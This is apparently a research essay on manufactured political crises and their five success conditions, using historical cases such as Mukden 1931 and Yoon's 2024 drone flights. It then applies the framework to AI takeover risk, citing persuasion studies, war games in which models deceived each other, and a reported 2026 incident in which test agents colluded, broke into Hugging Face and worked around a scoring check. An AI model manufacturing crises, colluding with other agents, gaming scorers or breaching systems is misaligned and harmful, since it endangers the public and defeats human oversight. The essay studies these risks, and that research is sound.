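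Someone who believes opportunities are discovered could answer that Americans were ready to like espresso all along and that 217 investors failed to notice. The investors' refusals fit both this explanation and the view that Schultz created the market. To decide between the two, we would need to know whether someone else would have built the same market if Schultz had given up, and we can't find that out. People who tried to create a market and failed rarely appear in texts for entrepreneurs, so we also can't infer from Starbucks's success how often creation works.

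Which theory is right matters little for the question of independence, because an abler entrepreneur has more opportunities on both, but it matters more for prevention. If an agent can only find openings, people can reduce the danger by guarding the moments when they are weak, whereas an agent that can also make openings may respond by creating one at a different moment.

An agent that lacks the control to create a particular opening might still be able to make openings more common. *Nabladot Analysis of Hybrid Theories in International Relations* (Cioffi-Revilla, 2022) describes a theory in which wars always grow out of earlier crises. The chance of war in a given period depends on how many crises occur and how likely each one is to escalate. If each of four crises has a 5 percent chance of leading to war, and the crises don't affect one another, the chance of at least one war is about 19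 percent. With eight crises, it is about 34 percent. An agent that could provoke four extra crises would therefore raise the chance of war considerably, even if it couldn't decide how any of them ended.

### The Spanish in Mexico and Peru

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are an example of all of this. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he and a much larger army of local allies took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured Atahualpa, the ruler of the Inca Empire.

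Pizarro succeeded partly because his men needed less of an opening than local rebels would have. Atahualpa had only just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war, and many of Huáscar's supporters were willing to work with the newcomers. Pizarro's 168 men could exploit that division to bring down an empire because they had horses, steel weapons and a plan to seize the ruler in an ambush. A band of local rebels the same size could hardly have done so.

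Recognizing an opportunity is harder to separate from being willing to act on it. On the coast of Mexico, Cortés learned that the Totonacs resented paying tribute to the Aztecs, and he later allied with Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs whose soldiers had at first fought him. Juan de Grijalva had visited the same coast a year earlier, traded for gold and sailed home. Grijalva had orders to explore and trade, not to settle. Cortés had similar orders but ignored them, so the two men may have differed as much in their willingness to disobey as in their ability to recognize the opportunity.

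Cortés also made openings. Bernal Díaz, a soldier on the expedition, tells how he persuaded the Totonacs to arrest five Aztec tribute collectors, then secretly freed two of them and sent them home with friendly words for the emperor, Moctezuma. The Totonacs were now in open revolt and needed Spanish protection, while Cortés could still pose as Moctezuma's friend. This was a manufactured crisis in the full sense, though it inflamed a real grievance and did not invent one. We have the story from the Spanish side, and Cortés's admirers enjoyed presenting him as a master of cunning. (Modern governments have staged crises too, and left better records.)

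Violence that the Spanish started could also go badly for them. In 1520, while Cortés was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado attacked worshippers at a festival in Tenochtitlan, claiming he had to prevent an uprising. The city's people then rose against him. Cortés returned but failed to restore order, and the Spanish position nearly collapsed as he lost hundreds of men fighting his way out of the city.

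Smallpox probably reached Mexico in 1520 with an expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés. It killed a great many people in Tenochtitlan before the final siege, including Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. The Spanish caused the epidemic without planning it, so for them as a group it was endogenous but not manufactured. For Cortés personally it was closer to luck, since his opponents had brought it. A European disease may also have killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac, whose death led to the war between Atahualpa and Huáscar, though historians disagree about what he died of. If it did, Europeans had helped create the division in Peru years before Pizarro arrived to exploit it.

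Not all of these openings were due to Spanish ability. The Tlaxcalans and other allies supplied most of the fighters at Tenochtitlan and had their own reasons for wanting the Aztecs gone. To them, Cortés was the outside shock, and they recognised the opportunity he brought. Narváez later led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with horses and steel weapons much like those of Cortés. He found no empire there with resentful subjects he could turn against their ruler, and only four members of the party are known to have survived.

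## How have people made their own openings, and how often did it work?

Some manufactured crises have gained their makers a great deal, but several of the best-documented ones failed or added little to a decision already made. In 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion beside a railway and used it as a pretext to take over Manchuria. In 2024, according to two South Korean courts, President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to provoke North Korea into an attack that would justify martial law, but North Korea did not attack. Much of the difference came from how much each plan depended on people the planners did not control.

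### Five conditions

Before its maker can gain from it, a manufactured crisis has to meet five conditions.

1. **Event.** Something happens, or enough people believe that it has.
2. **Blame.** People blame the party that the maker wants them to blame.
3. **Response.** The reaction loosens limits on what someone may do, or transfers power.
4. **Position.** The maker is in a position to benefit from that response.
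5. **Late exposure.** Nobody discovers the truth in time to stop the maker from gaining.

The burglar who posed as a nurse didn't have to blame anyone, since a grandmother's fall is nobody's fault. People who manufacture a political crisis usually do, because the response has to be aimed at someone.

All five conditions have to hold, so the least likely one largely decides the result. If four of them have a 90 percent chance each, given that the others hold, and the fifth has a 20 percent chance, the plan has a 13 percent chance of working. Making one of the 90 percent conditions certain raises this only to 15 percent, while increasing the 20 percent one to 90 percent raises it to 59 percent. A planner who can cause an incident but can't tell how the enemy will react therefore gains little from causing a bigger incident.

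An event can create an opening even if it never happened. In August 1964 President Lyndon Johnson told Americans that North Vietnamese boats had attacked US ships for a second time in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress authorised the use of force three days after the supposed attack, with only two senators voting against. *When Wars Begin* (Fisher, 2010) counts the second attack among the false claims that presidents have made about the need for war. The claim seems to have begun as an honest mistake by nervous crews at night, not as a manufactured crisis. But Congress would have voted much the same way if someone had invented the attack.

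### Mukden, 1931

Japan's Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese-controlled railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Some of its officers wanted Japan to take the whole region, which the government in Tokyo was not ready to do. On the night of 18 September 1931, these officers set off a small explosion beside the track near the city of Mukden, now Shenyang, and blamed Chinese soldiers. The damage was so slight that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The army held the city by the next day.

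The government in Tokyo announced that it wanted to keep the fighting from spreading. The officers carried on, Japanese troops crossed the border from Korea to help them without the emperor's permission, and the cabinet then agreed to pay for their deployment. In March 1932 the Japanese set up a puppet state called Manchukuo. In October, seven months later, a League of Nations commission rejected the claim of self-defence. The details of the plot came out only after Japan's defeat in 1945.

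All five conditions held, although the accusation against China was much more convincing in Japan than abroad. The plan also depended very little on how the enemy responded. Chinese commanders told their troops not to resist, and the Japanese army attacked them anyway.

An earlier plot in the same army did depend on the enemy, and it failed. In June 1928 Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku arranged the killing of Zhang Zuolin, the warlord who ruled Manchuria, hoping that the disorder afterwards would give the army a reason to move in. Zhang's officials hid his death for about two weeks, and the disorder never came. His son took over and sided with the Chinese Nationalist government before the end of the year, which was the opposite of what Kōmoto wanted.

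Whether the officers of 1931 gained depends on the period considered. Itagaki Seishirō, one of the two main planners, became Japan's war minister in 1938 but was hanged as a war criminal in 1948.

### Gleiwitz, 1939, and the Reichstag fire, 1933

On the evening of 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles took over a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a German citizen with Polish sympathies whom the police had arrested the day before. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

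The effect of a manufactured crisis is the difference between what happened and what its maker would have done without it. By that measure, the Gleiwitz incident had almost no effect on whether there would be a war. Hitler had first ordered the invasion of Poland for 26 August and then postponed it. On 22 August he had told his commanders that he would supply a propaganda reason for the war, and that it didn't need to be plausible because nobody would ask the victor whether he had told the truth. He would still have invaded without Gleiwitz. The incident also didn't keep Britain and France out of the war, which they declared on 3 September.

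Nafziger (2014), in *Going to War*, argues that states use force because of long-running disputes, which often also prompt artificial justifications. If so, counting every war that followed a staged incident would greatly exaggerate how many wars these incidents caused.

The Reichstag fire had much larger consequences, but most historians think the Nazis did not start it. Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks when the German parliament building burned on 27 February 1933. Police arrested a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, inside. The government blamed a communist conspiracy, and the next day President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly. Police arrested thousands of communists. In March the new parliament, with its 81 communist members in prison or in hiding, passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws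 without parliament's approval.

Most historians think van der Lubbe acted alone and the Nazis exploited a crisis they had not caused. A minority, including Benjamin Carter Hett, still argue that Nazis were involved in the fire. The effect on German law was the same either way. In December 1933, less than a year after the fire, a court acquitted the other four communists on trial. This discredited part of the official story, but by then Germany had no free press or opposition that could use the verdict.

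The Nazis staged the Gleiwitz incident and got little from it that they would not have had anyway, whereas the Reichstag fire, which they probably did not stage, gave them the legal basis for a dictatorship. Someone in a strong enough position when a crisis arrives may not need to make one, though Hitler could not have known in January that the Reichstag would burn in February.

### The Lavon affair, 1954

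In 1954 Britain was negotiating the withdrawal of its troops from the Suez Canal, and officers in Israeli military intelligence feared that Egypt would be more dangerous to Israel once the troops had gone. In July their agents in Egypt, most of them Egyptian Jews, planted small fire bombs at a post office and at American libraries in Cairo and Alexandria. The officers hoped that Britain and the United States would blame Egyptians and conclude that the country was unstable, and that Britain would then keep its troops there.

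On 23 July a bomb caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. Police arrested him and soon found the others. Egypt hanged two members of the network and imprisoned several more. Israel's defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned in 1955, still denying that he had given the order. Israeli politicians argued for years about who had given it.

Exposure ended the operation, but it would probably have failed even without the accident. Britain and Egypt agreed on the outline of the withdrawal on 27 July, four days after the arrest, and a few small fires were unlikely to change a decision that both governments had been approaching for months. The plan depended on the right people being blamed and on a foreign cabinet reversing its policy as a result. Cases like this one don't prove that exposure is what defeats manufactured crises, because the exposed plan had other weaknesses.

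### South Korea, 2024

The most recent major case is among the best documented because prosecutors brought it to court within about a year. In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times that month to drop propaganda leaflets. According to Michigan Public's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights*, an Associated Press report, the South Korean defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, issued a vague denial. His ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the accusation. Tensions rose sharply, but the two armies did not clash.

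The lack of a clash mattered because of South Korean law. *윤석열 '평양 무인기' 2심에서 징역 23년, 7년 줄었다*, a HuffPost Korea report (박, 2026), explains that Article 77 of the constitution allows a president to declare martial law only in wartime or a comparable national emergency. A North Korean attack would have come much closer to meeting that test than leaflets and angry statements did.

Yoon declared martial law anyway, in a televised address late on 3 December 2024. He accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces who sympathised with North Korea, and complained that the opposition had impeached senior officials and cut his budget. An order banned political activity, and he sent soldiers to the parliament and the election commission. Lawmakers got past the soldiers and police around the parliament and voted to overturn the declaration, and his cabinet lifted martial law about six hours after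 it began. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes the reversal to large crowds who came out quickly, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation among the security forces. Parliament soon impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office.

On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to 30 years in prison for benefiting the enemy and abuse of power. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026), the court found that the defendants meant to prompt an armed provocation, such as a local conflict, or to "create a national security crisis situation resulting from heightened military tension". It also found that the drone flights had harmed South Korea's security by revealing its military assets and leading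 the North to strengthen its defences. Kim Yong-hyun also received 30 years, five more than prosecutors had asked for. Yoon's lawyers argued that the flights were a legitimate response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had sent south earlier in 2024. North Korea did send the balloons, so if the courts are right about the motive, Yoon was inflaming an existing quarrel.

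The Seoul High Court cut Yoon's sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 on legal grounds, while taking much the same view of his aims. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), the judges found that he had approved the flights to create conditions for martial law, and called the attempt to trigger North Korean provocations "highly reprehensible". But they held that a person legally benefits the enemy only by actually damaging the country's military interests. 박 reports that they did not count the mere danger of a clash as damage, and considered it unproven that the defendants had meant to leak secrets such as the drones' routes. The court still upheld the conviction for benefiting the enemy and found several kinds of damage, according to 张 and 孙's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年*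 (2026).

The judges treated the flights as a single act that broke two laws, so only the more serious offence determined the punishment. They also took into account a seven-year sentence Yoon had already received in another case. They reduced Kim's sentence as well, to 23 years. Neither side announced a further appeal that day. Yoon is separately appealing a life sentence he received in February 2026 for leading an insurrection by declaring martial law.

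The event was the first of the five conditions to fail. The plan depended on North Korea doing something violent, but North Korea protested instead. It also correctly accused South Korea within days, so Yoon was not getting the misplaced blame he needed either. Lawmakers and crowds defeated his martial law declaration without needing to know why the drones had flown. The courts did not rule on his motive until about 18 months after the declaration, so exposure in the strict sense did not stop him.

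Prosecutors argued that the defendants had been prepared to risk anything from a local clash to all-out war. An attack might have helped their plan, because lawmakers might have stayed at home and soldiers might have obeyed more readily if shells had been falling near the border. But it might also have led the army to turn its attention north, leaving fewer soldiers to surround the parliament. We can't tell from this case how close the plan came to working, because nobody saw its later stages.

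### Why leaders want an excuse

Yoon went ahead without the crisis he had apparently wanted, as have many leaders who had already decided to fight. Lebow drew on 27 historical cases for *Between Peace and War*, first published in 1981. He used the term "justification of hostility" crises for confrontations in which one side has already chosen war. He compared them with brinkmanship, where a state threatens force in the hope that its opponent will back down, and with spinoff crises, which grow out of a war or conflict with someone else.

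Gurantz (2024), in *Pretexts for War and the Preinvasion Crisis in Ukraine*, explains why leaders manufacture pretexts. Their real reasons for war may be shameful, or too complicated to persuade anyone that it has to start now. An emergency gives them a simple case for war, and can lead people to support a government they would normally question. Gurantz cites the political scientist Michael Colaresi, who thinks it can be rational to give leaders the benefit of the doubt when the danger may be great, and to punish them later if they lied. A public incident may also show each person that everyone else now supports the war, even when many privately doubt the details.

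Lebow's category covers more than manufactured crises. Austria-Hungary used the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as a pretext for its ultimatum to Serbia, but it did not arrange the assassination. Gurantz also thinks Lebow exaggerated in treating justification as a separate type, because governments look for justification in every crisis, even when they sincerely hope to avoid war. Counting Lebow's cases would therefore not show how often states manufacture crises, let alone how often they succeed.

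A staged crisis can be exposed before it happens. In the months before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia tried to provoke or stage incidents that would justify an attack, and the United States published intelligence about these plans in advance. Gurantz argues that the disclosures, together with military restraint and serious diplomacy, undermined Russia's excuse and helped the United States win support for Ukraine, though he accepts that the effect is hard to measure. Russia lost sympathy, but it had an army on the border and invaded anyway. Early exposure would have done far more damage to a plan that needed other people's consent.

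### Do states jump through windows?

In a 1984 article on windows of opportunity, Lebow asked the opposite question, whether states go to war because a favourable moment has arrived. Many American strategists then worried about a "window of vulnerability", a period in which Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most land-based US missiles. Lebow looked to history for evidence that leaders attack when they have a temporary advantage, and concluded that they mostly don't. In 1905, for example, Germany did not attack France, even though France's ally Russia was crippled by revolution and defeat in a war with Japan. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when it alone had nuclear weapons.

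His test relied on historical comparison, not statistics. A window that nobody used leaves few traces, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether it was really open. Some leaders may have seen risks in 1905 that are easy to miss now. Still, the examples fit Most and Starr's point that opportunity is not enough without willingness.

Manufactured openings differ from these windows because the people who make them are usually already willing to use them. Suppose that a state gets 20 favourable moments in a century by luck and attacks in 2 of them, and that it creates 3 more and attacks in all 3. Only 3 of its 23 openings were manufactured, but they account for 3 of its 5 attacks. A low rate of attack when windows open is therefore reassuring about leaders who come upon an opening by chance, but much less reassuring about leaders who set out to make one.

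Lebow (2025), in *Why Nations Still Fight*, finds that states that start wars usually lose them and seldom reach their political goals. Their leaders choose when to start the war, and sometimes the excuse for it, but evidently misjudge what will follow. People who manufacture crises have not been especially good at predicting the results either. Kōmoto, for example, misjudged them in 1928.

### What happens after a state of emergency

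In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016 to see what usually follows when a crisis loosens the limits on a government, which studies of single plots can't show. They compared records of declared states of emergency with a measure of democracy from the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which combines the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on different countries. They found that democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative figure, so if a democracy had a 4 percent chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, its chance in an emergency year would be 7 percent.

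An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 percent, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Their article for general readers, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019), reported 54 cases in which democracy eroded substantially or broke down. When such a decline coincided with a state of emergency, democracy collapsed 86 percent of the time. The analysis allowed for other influences, including economic development and inequality.

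The comparison does not prove that emergencies cause the decline. A president who means to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency as one step among many, and would have found another way without it. Lührmann and Rooney allow for this possibility when they liken emergencies to a fever, saying that emergencies may be a symptom of an ailing democracy and may also speed up its decay.

Later studies suggest that the cause of the emergency matters. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) used data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Emergencies declared over armed conflict or mass protest were associated with a decline in democratic institutions, those over terrorist attacks had no clear effect, and those over natural disasters were associated with improvements. An earthquake can embarrass a government and lead volunteers and journalists to act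 more openly, as happened in Mexico in 1985. The paper offers its figures for the other kinds of emergency only on request, so readers can't easily check those results.

*The abuse of emergency provisions*, by Peltz, reports a similar result for established democracies between 1973 and 2018. States of emergency declared over domestic events that people caused were associated with democratic decline, while those declared over natural disasters were not. Peltz also found that abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and the opposition could investigate the government. This fits what happened in Seoul, where lawmakers could still meet and vote and the Constitutional Court could remove a president.

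None of these datasets separates manufactured emergencies from genuine ones. A manufactured crisis would probably be recorded under armed conflict, protest or terrorism, along with a much larger number of real wars and riots. The figures are evidence about what governments do with emergency powers once they have them, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can create the emergency.

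A leader who prefers to wait for a crisis seldom has to wait long. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) count at least 137 countries that had one or more states of emergency between 1985 and 2014. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared one in 2016 after his enemies attempted a coup and failed. According to Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. A leader who can wait has little reason to make a crisis, so those who do make one may mostly be in a hurry. An AI that people will hand the economy to anyway would also have little reason to make one.

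### Why the known cases mislead

Of the five manufactured crises described here, counting the killing of Zhang Zuolin, only Mukden clearly gave its makers what they wanted from the crisis itself. This doesn't mean the success rate is one in five, because the reasons people know about these cases are connected with how they turned out.

The most obvious problem is that a perfect deception is never discovered. Historians record the incident as an accident or as the crime of whoever took the blame. Failures are easier to find because police arrest the agents and courts publish judgments. On this reasoning, the real success rate is higher than the record suggests.

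But some failures also go unrecorded. If Yoon had given up after North Korea's protests and never declared martial law, the drone flights might have remained unexplained. A government that tries to provoke its neighbour and gets no reaction has good reason to keep quiet about it. If many attempts end this way, the real success rate could be lower than the recorded one.

A defeated government also loses control of its records. Much of what historians know about Mukden and Gleiwitz comes from captured documents and the trials after the Second World War. If Japan and Germany had won, both incidents might still be disputed. Historians therefore learn more about successful deceptions by governments that later collapsed than about those by governments that lasted.

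Suppose there have been 100 attempts, of which 30 succeeded, 30 ended in exposure, and 40 got no useful reaction and stayed secret. If historians have found all of the exposed plots but only 10 of the successful ones, they will calculate a success rate of 10 in 40, or 25 percent. If fallen governments have left records of all 30 successes, historians will calculate 30 in 60, or 50 percent. The true rate is 30 percent in both cases. Without knowing how many attempts of each kind remain hidden, we can't correct the calculated rate or even say whether it is too high or too low.

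Mistaken accusations also tend to inflate the count of successes, because people most naturally suspect whoever gained. For decades many people assumed that the Nazis had burned the Reichstag. The prevailing view now is that they did not, so anyone who counted the fire as a successful false flag probably counted a success that never happened.

The record is more useful for showing what is possible and where plans fail than for estimating how often they work. Mukden alone proves that a small group can manufacture a crisis and use it to gain a territory larger than France. The failures show that an opponent may not react, and we can learn this without knowing how many other attempts there were.

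### Openings made with standing power

The makers of these crises also all had an army, an office or a state intelligence service behind them already. This pattern is harder to explain away by the selection problem.

| Crisis | What the makers already held | What they needed from others | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchuria, 1928 | Posts in an army on the spot | Disorder among Zhang's followers | No takeover |
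| Mukden, 1931 | Posts in the same army | A government in Tokyo that would not stop them | Manchuria |
| Gleiwitz, 1939 | A dictatorship and its armed forces | Belief, at home and abroad | A war they had already planned |
| Egypt, 1954 | A state intelligence service | A change of policy in Britain | Arrests and a scandal |
| South Korea, 2024 | The presidency and command of the armed forces | An attack by North Korea | About six hours of martial law, then prison |

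People who manufactured a crisis usually already had the force they needed and wanted a justification for using it. Yoon commanded the army before any drone took off, but he lacked a reason that would make soldiers, officials and the public accept his using it against parliament. The Kwantung Army could have beaten the garrison at Mukden on any night that year, but it wanted an excuse that would make it hard for Tokyo to call the troops back. In the terms used for AI, these people had the capability and most of the affordances, and they manufactured a crisis to loosen the limits on using them.

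Emergency laws strengthen this pattern, because they give extra powers to whoever is already in office. An outsider who causes a crisis may only succeed in making the government stronger. An AI that could start a crisis but held no comparable position would have the same problem, unless the response itself handed it new means, as the pandemic does for Sable in the story by Yudkowsky and Soares. (A third party that provokes a war between two others may need less power of its own, if it gains from their losses.)

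Groups without a state have sometimes gained from provocation. In August 1955, fighters from the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, killed more than a hundred people around the town of Philippeville. French soldiers and settlers killed well over a thousand Muslims in reprisal, which drove many Algerians towards the FLN. But the FLN already had armed men and a following, and Algeria won independence only after seven more years of war.

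Van der Lubbe had neither. The prevailing view is that he set fire to the Reichstag alone, hoping to rouse German workers against the new government. Within a day, the government was using the fire to arrest his fellow communists. It executed him in January 1934.

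## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the question?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI system causing a crisis to gain power. AI agents have broken into another company's computers, and an AI model has sent the police a false tip about a murder, but disorder itself does not appear to have been the goal of any of these actions. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some of it concerns the skills needed to manufacture a crisis, and some concerns how people react when an AI causes trouble. Each piece bears on at least one of the five conditions for a manufactured crisis: event, blame, response, position and late exposure.

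The lack of a known case of an AI manufacturing a crisis is weak evidence about future systems. Existing systems may have been unable to do it, and METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models in 2026 mainly to their limited capabilities. An undetected success seems unlikely, because an AI that had gained much power from a crisis would probably have been noticed by now. Undetected failures are more plausible, because an AI that tried to provoke a reaction and got none might leave only an odd log entry.

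### Persuading people

Blame and response both depend on what people believe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with almost 7,000 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 15 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

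| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21.

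The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. These findings weaken the hope that the public would see through an invented incident. But no journalist or rival politician was contradicting the AI in these conversations, as someone surely would in a real crisis.

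AI's effect on opinion also mostly wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. That decline would matter a great deal to a party preparing for an election, but a manufactured crisis may require people to believe something for only a few days, about as long as Congress took to act over the Gulf of Tonkin.

A harder problem for a persuasive AI is getting people to talk to it. In survey experiments, researchers pay them to do so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two such experiments with 19,145 people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead studied 3,160 American voters who were given a chatbot to use for their own everyday tasks.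 After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view, which moved support by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert arguments had a detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

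The covert chatbot had to wait for openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60 percent. They estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks. This illustrates the difference between exogenous and endogenous openings on a very small scale, although the researchers made the openings and the chatbot only used them.

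Scarce openings were only part of the reason the covert arguments had less effect. Even if they affected only the 60 percent of users who encountered one, their average effect on those users was about a sixth of the open conversation's, so a passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument.

A crisis might remove both obstacles, since people talk about little else after an attack and many would ask a chatbot what had happened. But if a chatbot gave millions of people the same false account, it would be easy to catch. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and users soon noticed.

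An AI might also not need to persuade the public. The officers at Mukden needed a cabinet that would not stop them, and a plan like theirs depends on completely changing a few people's minds rather than slightly shifting many. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed the position they heard supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. But those participants had little at stake, whereas a minister deciding whether to send troops could lose their career and has advisers and intelligence reports to consult.

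### Simulated crises

A manufactured crisis helps its maker only if others react in the right way, and both Kōmoto in 1928 and Yoon in 2024 seem to have misjudged how others would react. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence on how well AI can predict reactions. In the study, three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

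The models deceived one another without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4's minor actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but its more serious actions usually went further than it had signalled. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever made a concession. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes.

The forecasts were often good, but some failed when errors did the most harm. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost all four against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, partly because its opponents still expected restraint. In one of these, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated sharply and won. An AI that manufactured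 a crisis based on such a forecast could misjudge the response, as Kōmoto did.

To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew about the change. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it now had a "madman" window, because its opponent might think it willing to escalate unpredictably. This is close to a model creating its own opportunity, but GPT-5.2 had helped cause the opening without planning it, so it was exploiting a crisis rather than manufacturing one.

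The rules explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game, so conceding would have been a poor move for anyone. Payne also gave one side in each game the role of aggressor, and some scenarios stated that the opportunity might not come again, so the models were partly repeating their instructions when they wrote about seizing a closing window.

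Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a different study design and found much less use of nuclear weapons. They asked eight models to advise a state in a crisis by picking one of five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and under 2 percent recommended using them.

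Payne's 95 percent is higher partly because it counts games, while their figure counts single answers. His games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the scoring, the assigned roles and how two models in a contest react to each other.

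The answers also varied in ways that make it doubtful that a model has a settled attitude to war. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in policy. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a scripted crisis in which a model makes one decision and only the language varies. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary of the result, some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

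Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put human players through the same exercises, so their results can't show that AI is more warlike than people. (Both cite an earlier war game about the United States and China in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.)

The main limitation of these studies is that the crisis had already begun before the models were involved. They provide evidence about the response condition, but almost none about whether an AI would manufacture a crisis. A more direct test would begin in a peaceful world and include, among many ordinary options, a way to fabricate an incident, with a penalty if anyone discovered the fabrication. Researchers could then see whether any models chose that option, and whether more capable models did so more often or more successfully.

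### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

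The event and position conditions now look easier to meet, because AI agents caused a serious incident at another company and obtained access that nobody had meant them to have. But they did not try to alarm the public, blame someone else or profit from the reaction.

They also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and much of their work went into getting around this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put the check in place.

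In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. This weakens the argument that each of many AIs would leave it to another to risk starting a collapse. But these agents had unusually good reasons to cooperate, since they faced the same scorer and many were copies of one model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. AIs from different developers, with different aims, might be less willing to take risks for one another.

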